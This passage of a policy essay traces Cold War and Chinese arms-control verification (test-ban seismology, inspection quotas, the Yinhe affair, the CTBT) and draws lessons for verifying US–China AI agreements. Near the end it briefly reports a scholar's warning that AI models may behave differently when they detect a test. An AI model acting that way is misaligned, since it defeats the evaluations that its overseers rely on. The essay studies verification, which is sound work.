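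Each side thought the other's order of steps was a trap. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs in return for a promise. The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, which *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, gives as a reason for keeping the weapons until controls worked. Under the American plan, foreigners would have learned where Soviet mines and factories were while the United States was still armed, and Washington could have halted the process at any stage. Forty years later, Potyarkin and Kortunov, writing for a Soviet publisher, maintained that the proposed control authority would have put Soviet production under American control.

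Better inspection would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet government could concede inspection on paper without wanting a deal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that a Soviet physicist warned in October 1946 that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council left the vote without effect.

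### Control posts and Open Skies

The Soviet position changed after Stalin's death in 1953. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation proposed placing international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. The posts would open during the first stage of disarmament instead of after it. *The politics of verification*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this as a major concession to Western demands. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, welcomed the proposal the next day. A week later the United States suspended the talks, and then withdrew all its earlier positions.

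In July President Eisenhower proposed a different plan, later known as Open Skies. Each country would let the other's reconnaissance aircraft fly anywhere over its territory, and the two would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments. SIPRI accepts that American leaders feared a surprise attack, but points out that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces first and mainly lacked an accurate list of targets. Aerial photographs would have supplied one. A measure that reassured Washington would thus have made the Soviet Union easier to attack, which is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe.

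The Soviet Union refused. SIPRI reports that many people believe the Americans expected it to. A year later the United States began photographing Soviet territory from U-2 spy planes without permission.

### What the experts agreed in 1958

Public pressure for a test ban grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Tests in the air were easy to detect, since they produced sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Deep underground tests were harder to identify because they produced only seismic waves, which thousands of earthquakes also produced.

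From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to police a test ban. They had very little evidence about underground tests, because the United States had carried out the world's only fully contained underground nuclear explosion the previous September. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to the force of 1,700 tons of TNT.

The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. The Western scientists wanted a clear first movement at five stations to be sure which it was. Smaller explosions required stations that were closer together.

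The Americans calculated that the world needed about 650 stations to monitor explosions of one kiloton. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 and suggested also using existing earthquake stations. Western scientists objected that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires.

The two sides settled on a British compromise, a monitoring network designed for five-kiloton explosions. It would have 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about 30 specialists, and ten ships. Between 15 and 20 posts would be in the Soviet Union. The network would identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 a year worldwide for inspectors to investigate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each event. The team would look for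 fresh tunnels and signs of heavy transport, and might finally have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

Herbert Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an internal CIA article, recalled that many American delegates had arrived expecting the Soviets to seek a system they could cheat, but left with a different view. The Soviets had accepted the principle of inspection and pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, which would be an odd request from a government planning secret tests. Scoville thought the network would deter violations if inspectors could visit suspicious sites, but could not prevent deep underground tests of even moderate size without those visits.

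The experts left the diplomats to decide which suspicious events would lead to an inspection. The West wanted all of them inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before treaty negotiations began, the United States carried out another test series in Nevada, Hardtack II. Only two of its eight underground explosions produced enough seismic data to judge the network. Those data suggested that underground explosions made weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would produce similar signals. On 5 January 1959 Wadsworth told his Soviet counterpart that the agreed network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, four times the threshold in the experts' report.

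Carl Romney, an American air force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The Soviets at first refused to consider the new data because the Americans had not used the instruments the experts had specified. They later made a better objection, that the Americans had lowered their averages by including stations at distances where the structure of the Earth weakens seismic waves.

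Romney's estimate was far too high. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the true number was approximately zero, and seismologists knew this by the early 1970s. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated the sensitivity of a good network and misjudged how strongly explosions shake the ground.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a second, theoretical problem when he proposed that a violator could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is so low that the rock only flexes and springs back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this effect, called **cavity decoupling**, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton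 explosion might look roughly like a one-kiloton explosion.

Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, and Latter presented the theory to the Soviets in late 1959. Bethe thought the Soviets seemed stunned. They asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money looking for ways to evade it, but they conceded that the theory was valid. Small experiments with conventional explosives supported it, though the effect was smaller than Latter had calculated.

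Digging a cavity for a nuclear explosion proved difficult even when no one was trying to keep the work secret. In 1962 American engineers planned one for an explosion of only a tenth of a kiloton, and estimated that it would take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

### A treaty limited to what could be measured

In February 1960 the United States proposed to deal with the uncertainty by leaving small underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty would ban underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American scientists estimated to be about 19 or 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of 30% of unidentified events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviets accepted the threshold but not the inspection quota, and they wanted a moratorium on smaller tests.

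Nobody knew how unequal the threshold would have been. Magnitude depends on the rock as well as the bomb, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. Richards and Zavales give the formulas that scientists used at different times, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

| Formula | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | Nevada, as understood in 1960 | 19 kilotons |
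| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, as understood in 1981 | about 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site, as understood in 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

The same limit would have let the United States test bombs four times as large as those the Soviet Union could test.

The negotiators kept arguing about who would staff the control posts, how many there would be and when inspections would start. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed two weeks later. The flight also made it harder to persuade Soviet officials that foreign inspectors would look only for nuclear tests.

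### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

While they negotiated, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing without any agreed means of verification. Eisenhower had offered a one-year halt from 31 October 1958 if the Soviets also stopped, and the pause lasted almost three years. American officials disagreed about it throughout. Time reported that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to resume tests that produced little fallout, while the president's science advisers favoured a full suspension. The advisers had concluded in April 1958 that a ban would preserve the American technical lead, according to an official record held by ICAAD.

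The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union openly withdrew and, on 1 September 1961, began its largest series of tests up to then, including an explosion estimated at 58 megatons. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviets would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating.

Everyone could see the Soviet tests, so better detection would not have helped. The Soviets had gained their advantage by preparing. A panel led by Bethe concluded that they had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked as if the United States intended to resume testing. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. For the rest of the negotiations, American opponents of a ban could cite the episode as evidence against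 relying on a Soviet promise.

### Three against seven

By 1962 the technical findings were mostly encouraging. Vela, an American research programme, had found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated earlier. Better instruments could also detect weaker signals.

Reasons for doubt remained. In December 1961 the United States had exploded a three-kiloton device in a salt formation in New Mexico. Stations in Japan and Sweden detected it, but analysts estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. Under the Soviet proposals it would have counted as an earthquake and escaped inspection.

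Meanwhile, the number of inspections that each side proposed for Soviet territory kept changing:

| Date | American demand per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

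SIPRI reports that the Americans had a fall-back position of six on-site inspections a year, which they never revealed. The two sides also discussed placing unmanned seismic stations, nicknamed black boxes, on Soviet soil. The Americans wanted at least seven stations and the Soviets would accept three, which were coincidentally the same numbers as in the dispute over inspections.

A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and then felt foolish when Washington asked for more.

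How much difference would four more inspections have made? American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. Suppose there are 15, some of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. The chance that they expose at least one test is then:

| Secret tests | If inspectors always find the evidence | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
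|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 20% | 47% |
| 3 | yes | 52% | 88% |
| 1 | no, half the time | 10% | 23% |
| 3 | no, half the time | 28% | 56% |

Under the illustrative payoffs given earlier, deterring a moderately tempted cheater requires a 38% chance of detection. If inspectors always find the evidence, a quota of seven inspections is enough to deter a single test, but a quota of three is not. Either quota deters a cheater who needs three tests. If inspectors find the evidence only half the time, neither quota deters a single test, and only the quota of seven deters a series of three.

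The smaller inspection quota was favoured by the fact that a cheater developing a new weapon would probably need several tests, and inspectors would start with the most suspicious events. But a ban on all tests would also have left many events below magnitude 4.75 to investigate, which favoured the larger quota. Seismology could not determine how many tests a cheater would need or how much risk was acceptable.

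The United States and the Soviet Union were further apart than their proposed inspection quotas suggested. They had not agreed how inspections would work, and the United States presented its figure as a technical requirement while the Soviet Union treated the number as a political question.

### The treaty that left out the hard part

In March 1963 Romney told a congressional committee that the proposed system could detect most one-kiloton tests in granite, but that setting off the explosion in a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 200. Edward Teller, the best-known opponent of a ban, had already warned Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would mean an unpoliced moratorium. A treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive ban would probably have failed there even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections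 to allow.

On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in ten days and signed it on 5 August. The treaty did not provide for inspectors or control posts, so each side would rely on its own instruments to detect violations.

The treaty allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. This condition stopped a state from covering a bomb with a little earth and calling the test underground. It also defined a violation by the spread of debris, which a neighbouring state could measure on its own territory.

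The American military supported the treaty on condition that the United States continue an extensive underground test programme, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its monitoring. That readiness was a sensible precaution, because the Soviet Union had suddenly resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and could do so again. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963.

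The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of nuclear weapons. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Whether the doubts were technical or political

*The Politics of Verification*, Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, examines why disputes over verification start and how they are settled, at least temporarily. In Mark Daley's summary, Gallagher argues that technical evidence rules out some positions, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, so the capability of the instruments does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Opponents of a deal can also use real uncertainty to set a standard that no system could meet.

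In *Arms Control and Verification*, by contrast, Chayes (2021) describes the technology for detecting underground tests as inadequate and also notes that the Soviet Union resisted the American demand for seven inspections.

Doubts about detecting underground tests were well founded in 1959. Scientists had usable data from only three explosions, and the physics of cavity decoupling, which muffles a blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, was sound. A careful government could reasonably have refused to rely on a detection network designed the previous summer for its security, especially when the Soviet Union insisted on a veto over inspections.

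By 1963, the technical limits of detection are a weaker explanation for the failure to ban all tests. In 1958 the American delegation had accepted a monitoring network designed to detect explosions of five kilotons, and in 1960 its government had offered to exempt tests below about 20 kilotons from the ban. In 1962 a panel led by Paul Nitze estimated that the proposed monitoring system could detect explosions of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in the type of rock used for most American tests. Despite this improvement, Nitze objected that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons design with tests too small to detect.

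Nitze's standard was not necessarily a pretext, because a complete ban needed better verification than the 1960 proposal did. The proposal would have let both countries test below the threshold, so an undetected small test would have given neither an advantage. Under a complete ban, only a cheater would have tested, and an undetected test could have given it an advantage.

Later evidence supports Gallagher. By the late 1960s, seismologists could distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of waves, because earthquakes produce surface waves that are on average more than six times as strong as those from explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude that this met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, and they think the network proposed in 1958 would have been about ten times as sensitive as that standard required. If almost no events had remained unidentified, three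 inspections a year would have been plenty.

But the officials of 1963 couldn't have known this, and they may have made their mistaken estimate honestly. It is likely that technical doubt ruled out a complete ban in 1959, and that by 1963 it mainly gave people who wanted to keep testing a respectable reason to refuse one. The National Security Archive (2003) found that pressure on both sides to test shaped the final treaty.

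In later cases, governments used verification in this way more openly. The chief American negotiator in the missile talks of 1969 to 1972, quoted by SIPRI, recalled that President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning multiple warheads. He thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, found that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

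### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is to restrict things that each side can observe. Negotiators took only ten days to agree on a test ban that didn't need inspectors, after spending nearly five years on one that did. For AI, this favours a cap on chips or on very large data centres over a limit on automated research. It also suggests defining violations by their visible signs, so a deal could forbid any unregistered site above a certain power capacity, whatever its purpose.

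A partial deal may shift development to whatever it leaves out. After 1963 the superpowers tested underground. AI developers under a cap on large training runs could likewise put more effort into better algorithms. A partial deal might still be worthwhile if it prevented a specific harm, as the 1963 treaty did. It was lucky, though, that the nuclear tests that were easiest to see were also the ones that contaminated milk. The most dangerous AI work could take place inside a company, where outsiders see very little.

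A compute threshold could also turn out to be unequal, as the seismic threshold of magnitude 4.75 did. If Chinese developers needed half as much computation as American ones to reach the same capability, an equal cap would let China build stronger models. Negotiators would need a way to revise the number without renegotiating the whole agreement.

Opponents can raise the standard for an AI deal as they did for a test ban. Training spread over many small sites could be the equivalent of Latter's cavity, a plausible evasion that nobody has tried at the scale that matters. Daley warns that people will present some demands as engineering requirements when their purpose is to kill the agreement. He proposes that both sides agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who pays for the tests and have independent teams repeat them. Supporters of a deal would have to accept the risk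 that the tests might show that a feared evasion works.

Other parts of this history don't apply well to AI. Instruments in another country can record the waves a nuclear explosion sends through the Earth, but a training run sends no such signal abroad. Test ban monitors also had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, which occur naturally, whereas an AI developer can deliberately design its permitted work to hide forbidden work.

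A missed nuclear test also mattered less than a missed training run might. Both superpowers already had large arsenals, so one secret explosion of a few kilotons would not have changed the balance between them. A government that thinks a single training run could be decisive has more reason to insist on inspections than Kennedy had when he asked for seven a year.

A test ban also became easier to verify over time. Seismographs improved while the physics of explosions stayed the same, so the tests that the 1963 treaty left out became easier to detect. Better algorithms make AI verification harder, because they reduce the number of chips a violator has to hide. Governments that postpone the hardest part of an AI deal to verify until instruments improve may find that it has become even harder to check.

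## China's record on intrusive verification

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, fourteen months before China's first nuclear test. The Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud. The treaty allowed the three signatories to go on testing underground, but a country that had never built a bomb would have had to begin with underground tests, the most difficult kind, if it joined. China called instead for a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons.

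China had some reason to feel targeted. In July President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help limit or prevent China's nuclear programme. China objected to a limit that would have restricted it far more than the countries already ahead, and its diplomats have often repeated that objection. Verification played no part in the quarrel, since the treaty provided for no inspectors.

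China joined the arms control system gradually. It took a seat at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1980, the year of its last atmospheric nuclear test, and joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and so does not require inspections of its weapons plants. In January 1993 it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for challenge inspections.

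Around 1980, China also let the United States equip two listening stations in Xinjiang, in its far west, to track Soviet missile tests. Chinese technicians ran them, and both countries received the data. So even then the government accepted some foreign monitoring equipment on its soil, at least when the target was the Soviet Union.

### The Yinhe

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies reported that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship bound for the Persian Gulf, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, two chemicals used to make poison gases, to Iran. John Tkacik, then the lead China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalls in an oral history excerpted by van Heijst (2018) that officials considered the report "solid gold".

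The CIA worried that if Washington told Beijing what it knew, someone would remove the evidence. American diplomats therefore first asked the Foreign Ministry only whether Chinese law allowed the export of such a chemical. The ministry said the next day that the law did not. Tkacik believed that Sha Zukang, later China's ambassador in the test-ban talks, handled the question. The Americans made their specific accusation only after the ship had left Chinese ports.

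China denied that the ship was carrying the chemicals. According to Tkacik, customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest, but the crew had packed the hold too tightly for anyone to open the container. American military attachés watched the ship throughout its stop in Jakarta, and American planes and warships tracked it around the Gulf. President Jiang Zemin personally assured visiting members of Congress that the chemicals were not on board, and China offered to have the cargo checked in Dubai, The Independent reported.

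The ship spent 24 days at sea while governments argued about where it could dock. Saudi officials then led a search in the port of Dammam, with large American and Chinese delegations present. The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The State Department later admitted that a search of the ship's 600 containers had found no evidence of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

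Nobody outside the two governments knows what went wrong. American officials suggested that the crew had dumped the cargo. Directors of the shipping line called this "absolutely impossible" and demanded an apology and $12.93 million in damages, according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. James Lilley, a former American ambassador to China, thought the United States had fallen into a trap (Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*), but Tkacik never found out whether it was a trap or bad luck.

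Stanford University News Service (1994) reported an account from Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford. His sources in China told him that the chemicals had been on the original loading list, but that Chinese customs stopped the export after the government learned of them by intercepting an American agent's report. If that is right, the report was correct when the agent sent it, and its interception had led China to stop the shipment before Washington made its accusation. A private warning would also have stopped the shipment, without the humiliation.

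The wider suspicion was reasonable. In May 1997 the United States sanctioned five Chinese citizens, two Chinese companies and a Hong Kong company for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms*, 1997). But Tkacik says that after the Yinhe, Chinese officials brought up the ship whenever Americans presented them with intelligence, and refused to listen. An official Chinese magazine argued that the accusation reflected the fixed attitudes of "some Americans" rather than an isolated mistake (South China Morning Post, *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*).

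### The test-ban talks of 1994 to 1996

Four months after the search, negotiations began in Geneva on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. It was the first important multilateral disarmament treaty that China helped to negotiate from beginning to end, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, by Zou Yunhua, who took part in the talks for China.

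The treaty set up a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions through the ground, the sea and the air. China proposed adding international satellites and about 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by an observer who reported on the talks from Geneva. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive and expected to get similar information from national and commercial ones. Experts also doubted that the sensors could distinguish a bomb from lightning.

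The proposal to give the treaty organisation its own satellites failed, but it made sense for a government that had just been through the Yinhe affair. With its own satellites, the organisation would not have depended on what the United States chose to share.

China also tried, unsuccessfully, to stop countries from using their own intelligence to justify an inspection. It wanted every request to be based on the international network's data. The treaty lets a government cite information from its national technical means, but the information must be technical and collected consistently with international law, so reports from spies don't count. After the negotiations, Sha Zukang complained that the treaty had put national technical means on a par with the international network, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank.

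The inspections themselves caused the longest dispute. The United States wanted quick access, because aftershocks soon stop and some radioactive gases decay quickly. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections to be rare and allowed only after compulsory consultations had failed. Johnson reports that China took the most extreme position among the nuclear powers, citing espionage and interference in its affairs.

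The voting rule affected how easily the treaty's executive council could block an inspection. Under a "red light" procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while a "green light" procedure requires the council to approve it first. China wanted a green light with a two-thirds majority, or 34 of the council's 51 votes. In August 1996 China and the United States settled on 30, halfway between that and a simple majority of 26.

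China had accepted a "red light" rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. It signed that convention six months before the Yinhe affair and took a harder line afterward, in the Geneva test-ban talks. That timing is weak evidence that the affair caused the change, because a nuclear test site holds far more valuable secrets than most chemical plants, and India, Israel and Pakistan took similar positions without having had a similar incident.

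Like China, the United States worried about inspectors. According to Johnson, it demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the chemical weapons convention in 1984, then retreated when the Soviet Union accepted. In 1991 it proposed a much weaker procedure, which most of its allies disliked but China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously welcomed.

China signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The treaty can't take effect until all 44 countries it names have ratified it, and Zou lists a similar condition among China's two toughest demands. Inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect, so China has never had to host one, and no country could demand one over the American allegation that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020.

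### What China has let outsiders check

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and has since hosted hundreds of inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. The convention also benefits China by obliging Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. In August and September 2026, the organisation's director-general and diplomats from 12 countries toured disposal sites in Jilin Province, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026).

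In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than its basic safeguards. China's version is less intrusive than this suggests, because it mainly requires China to report nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons, which helps the agency look for secret programmes in those countries. China chooses which of its civilian plants the agency may inspect. It can also become less open without breaching a treaty. After 2017, for example, it stopped making its voluntary annual declarations of civilian plutonium.

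The test-ban treaty organisation certified its first monitoring station in China only in December 2016, twenty years after the treaty was signed. Certification then sped up, with five stations certified within one year, according to CGTN's *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation*. Chinese staff run the stations, which send their data to an international centre in Vienna.

A dispute over company audits may be a better guide to how China would respond to AI verification than any of these treaties. For more than a decade, China refused to let the American audit regulator inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would force such companies off American exchanges if the refusal lasted three years. China gave way in August 2022. More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong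 Kong examining complete, uncensored audit files.

| Regime | What China accepted | What stayed closed or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Routine inspections of declared sites, and the risk of a challenge inspection | Sensitive areas, under managed access |
| IAEA agreements | Inspections at civilian plants that China has listed, reports on nuclear trade | All military sites |
| Test ban | Monitoring stations on its territory | Inspections until the treaty takes effect |
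| Company audits | Foreign inspectors reading complete files | Visits took place in Hong Kong, not on the mainland |
| American and Russian nuclear limits | Nothing | Numbers and locations of warheads and missiles |

### Staying out of American and Russian limits

China has never joined the treaties that limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed it to join talks on a successor treaty. Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied in July 2020 that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's size, which he knew would not happen. China agreed to one round of nuclear arms control talks with the Biden administration in November 2023, then suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

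In April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the country practised "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". The government publishes its doctrine, including a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but not the size of its arsenal, which outsiders have had to work out for themselves. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 unannounced missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern and western China.

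### Why China has resisted

Secrecy helps protect a small arsenal. If inspections revealed the positions of 20 missiles, a country with 100 would have exposed a fifth of its force to a surprise attack, while a country with 1,000 would have exposed only a fiftieth. This is the clearest case of what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement, and it explains why chemical inspectors can visit pesticide factories but nobody may count warheads. It also implies that China should become more open as its arsenal grows. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020, to about 600 warheads in 2025, but the country has shown no sign of becoming more open so far. That may change once Chinese planners feel that enough of their missiles would survive an attack.

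Sovereignty is the reason Chinese officials give most readily, but it explains less. China has admitted foreign inspectors hundreds of times, so it doesn't object to them as such. Sovereignty better explains the conditions China attaches. It prefers a multilateral body to a rival's officials, consultations before a visit, and a vote that a hostile government can't win alone.

China's distrust of American intelligence explains the fight over national technical means, though the Yinhe incident probably strengthened that distrust more than it created it. In the 1990s China also had a practical complaint, because the United States could watch Chinese sites from space much better than China could watch American ones. That has changed now that China has hundreds of observation satellites.

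The argument that China was bargaining rests on timing. China wanted to continue testing until 1996, as the Acronym Institute notes, and it carried out six tests during the talks. Every dispute over satellites or voting rules gave it more time to test. It conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium to start the next day and signed the treaty within two months. However, it was still holding out for a stricter voting rule in August, when delay no longer helped it. This suggests that it did fear abusive inspections, even if that fear was also convenient.

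The audit dispute fits bargaining best. China's objections had sounded like matters of principle, and gave way when the price of keeping them rose.

### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, coordination with China, and tighter controls on the chips it could buy. Chinese officials attacked his motives. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that all parties should work together, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan reports. An editorial in the state-run Global Times described the essay as a Cold War playbook.

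This repeated the 1963 complaint that the leader was offering a limit designed to keep itself ahead. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

Days earlier, three US security agencies had raised tensions by accusing Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, but it also defended distillation, the technique in question, as normal in the industry (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The Yinhe dispute was about a fact that inspectors could check by opening a container. This dispute is about whether the conduct is wrong, which inspectors can't settle unless an agreement has first defined a violation.

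None of these replies amounts to a refusal of talks or verification. Technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), said Xi wanted a serious dialogue on frontier model safety. He added that the two countries had yet to agree on basic points, such as which models to test and how.

### What Chinese experts propose

Some Chinese scholars openly favour verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong (2026) argues that governments are wrong to try to build trust before they cooperate. Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other. Dong wants repeatable third-party tests before a model's release, records of what the model did that nobody can secretly alter, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights.

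Dong criticises both governments. Dong argues that Beijing can't separate tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that Washington gets little reassurance from an open pledge that no outsider can check. Dong also warns that AI is harder to verify than weapons in one respect, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. Checks would therefore have to be continuous and jointly designed.

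Almost all of this concerns whether a model is safe. Checking whether a government has kept to a cap on chips or training runs is a different and more threatening task, because it requires looking for things the government may be hiding.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), also from Tsinghua, proposes more modest steps, including a regular technical working group on testing and incident reporting, voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, and emergency contacts in each government. Xiao asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, and wants scientists to be able to talk without risking future travel. Xiao admits that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, which leaves Washington to shape much of it.

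It isn't clear who in Beijing would write a verification proposal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in AI, none of them clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The American government is similarly divided, and in both countries most of the people who can test a model lack the authority to negotiate about it.

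The paper by Shih and colleagues addresses the subject most directly. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published it on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, two Chinese scholars of international relations. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation between the two countries, then examine how broad goals for AI could become concrete, checkable claims. They write that finding a workable arrangement would mean involving public authorities and industry.

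Its three approaches would probably meet different receptions in Beijing:

- **Oversight** relies on people and institutions with access to a developer. It is closest to the on-site inspections China resisted in Geneva, although chemical inspectors and auditors show that China can accept such access.
- **Proof** relies on evidence that the developer produces and an outsider can test, such as a cryptographic proof. It should worry China least, since the data stays at home.
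- **Infrastructure** relies on the chips and data centres themselves. The test-ban stations are an encouraging precedent if Chinese staff run the equipment and both sides receive the data. American-designed chips that report their own activity would be a much harder sell.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing of methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The programme ended after a congressional committee in 1999 accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

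### What to expect in an AI deal

On this record, China would be more likely to accept routine checks by an international body that applies the same rules to everyone than inspections triggered by American intelligence. It would ask for consultations first, which could give a violator time to finish a forbidden training run.

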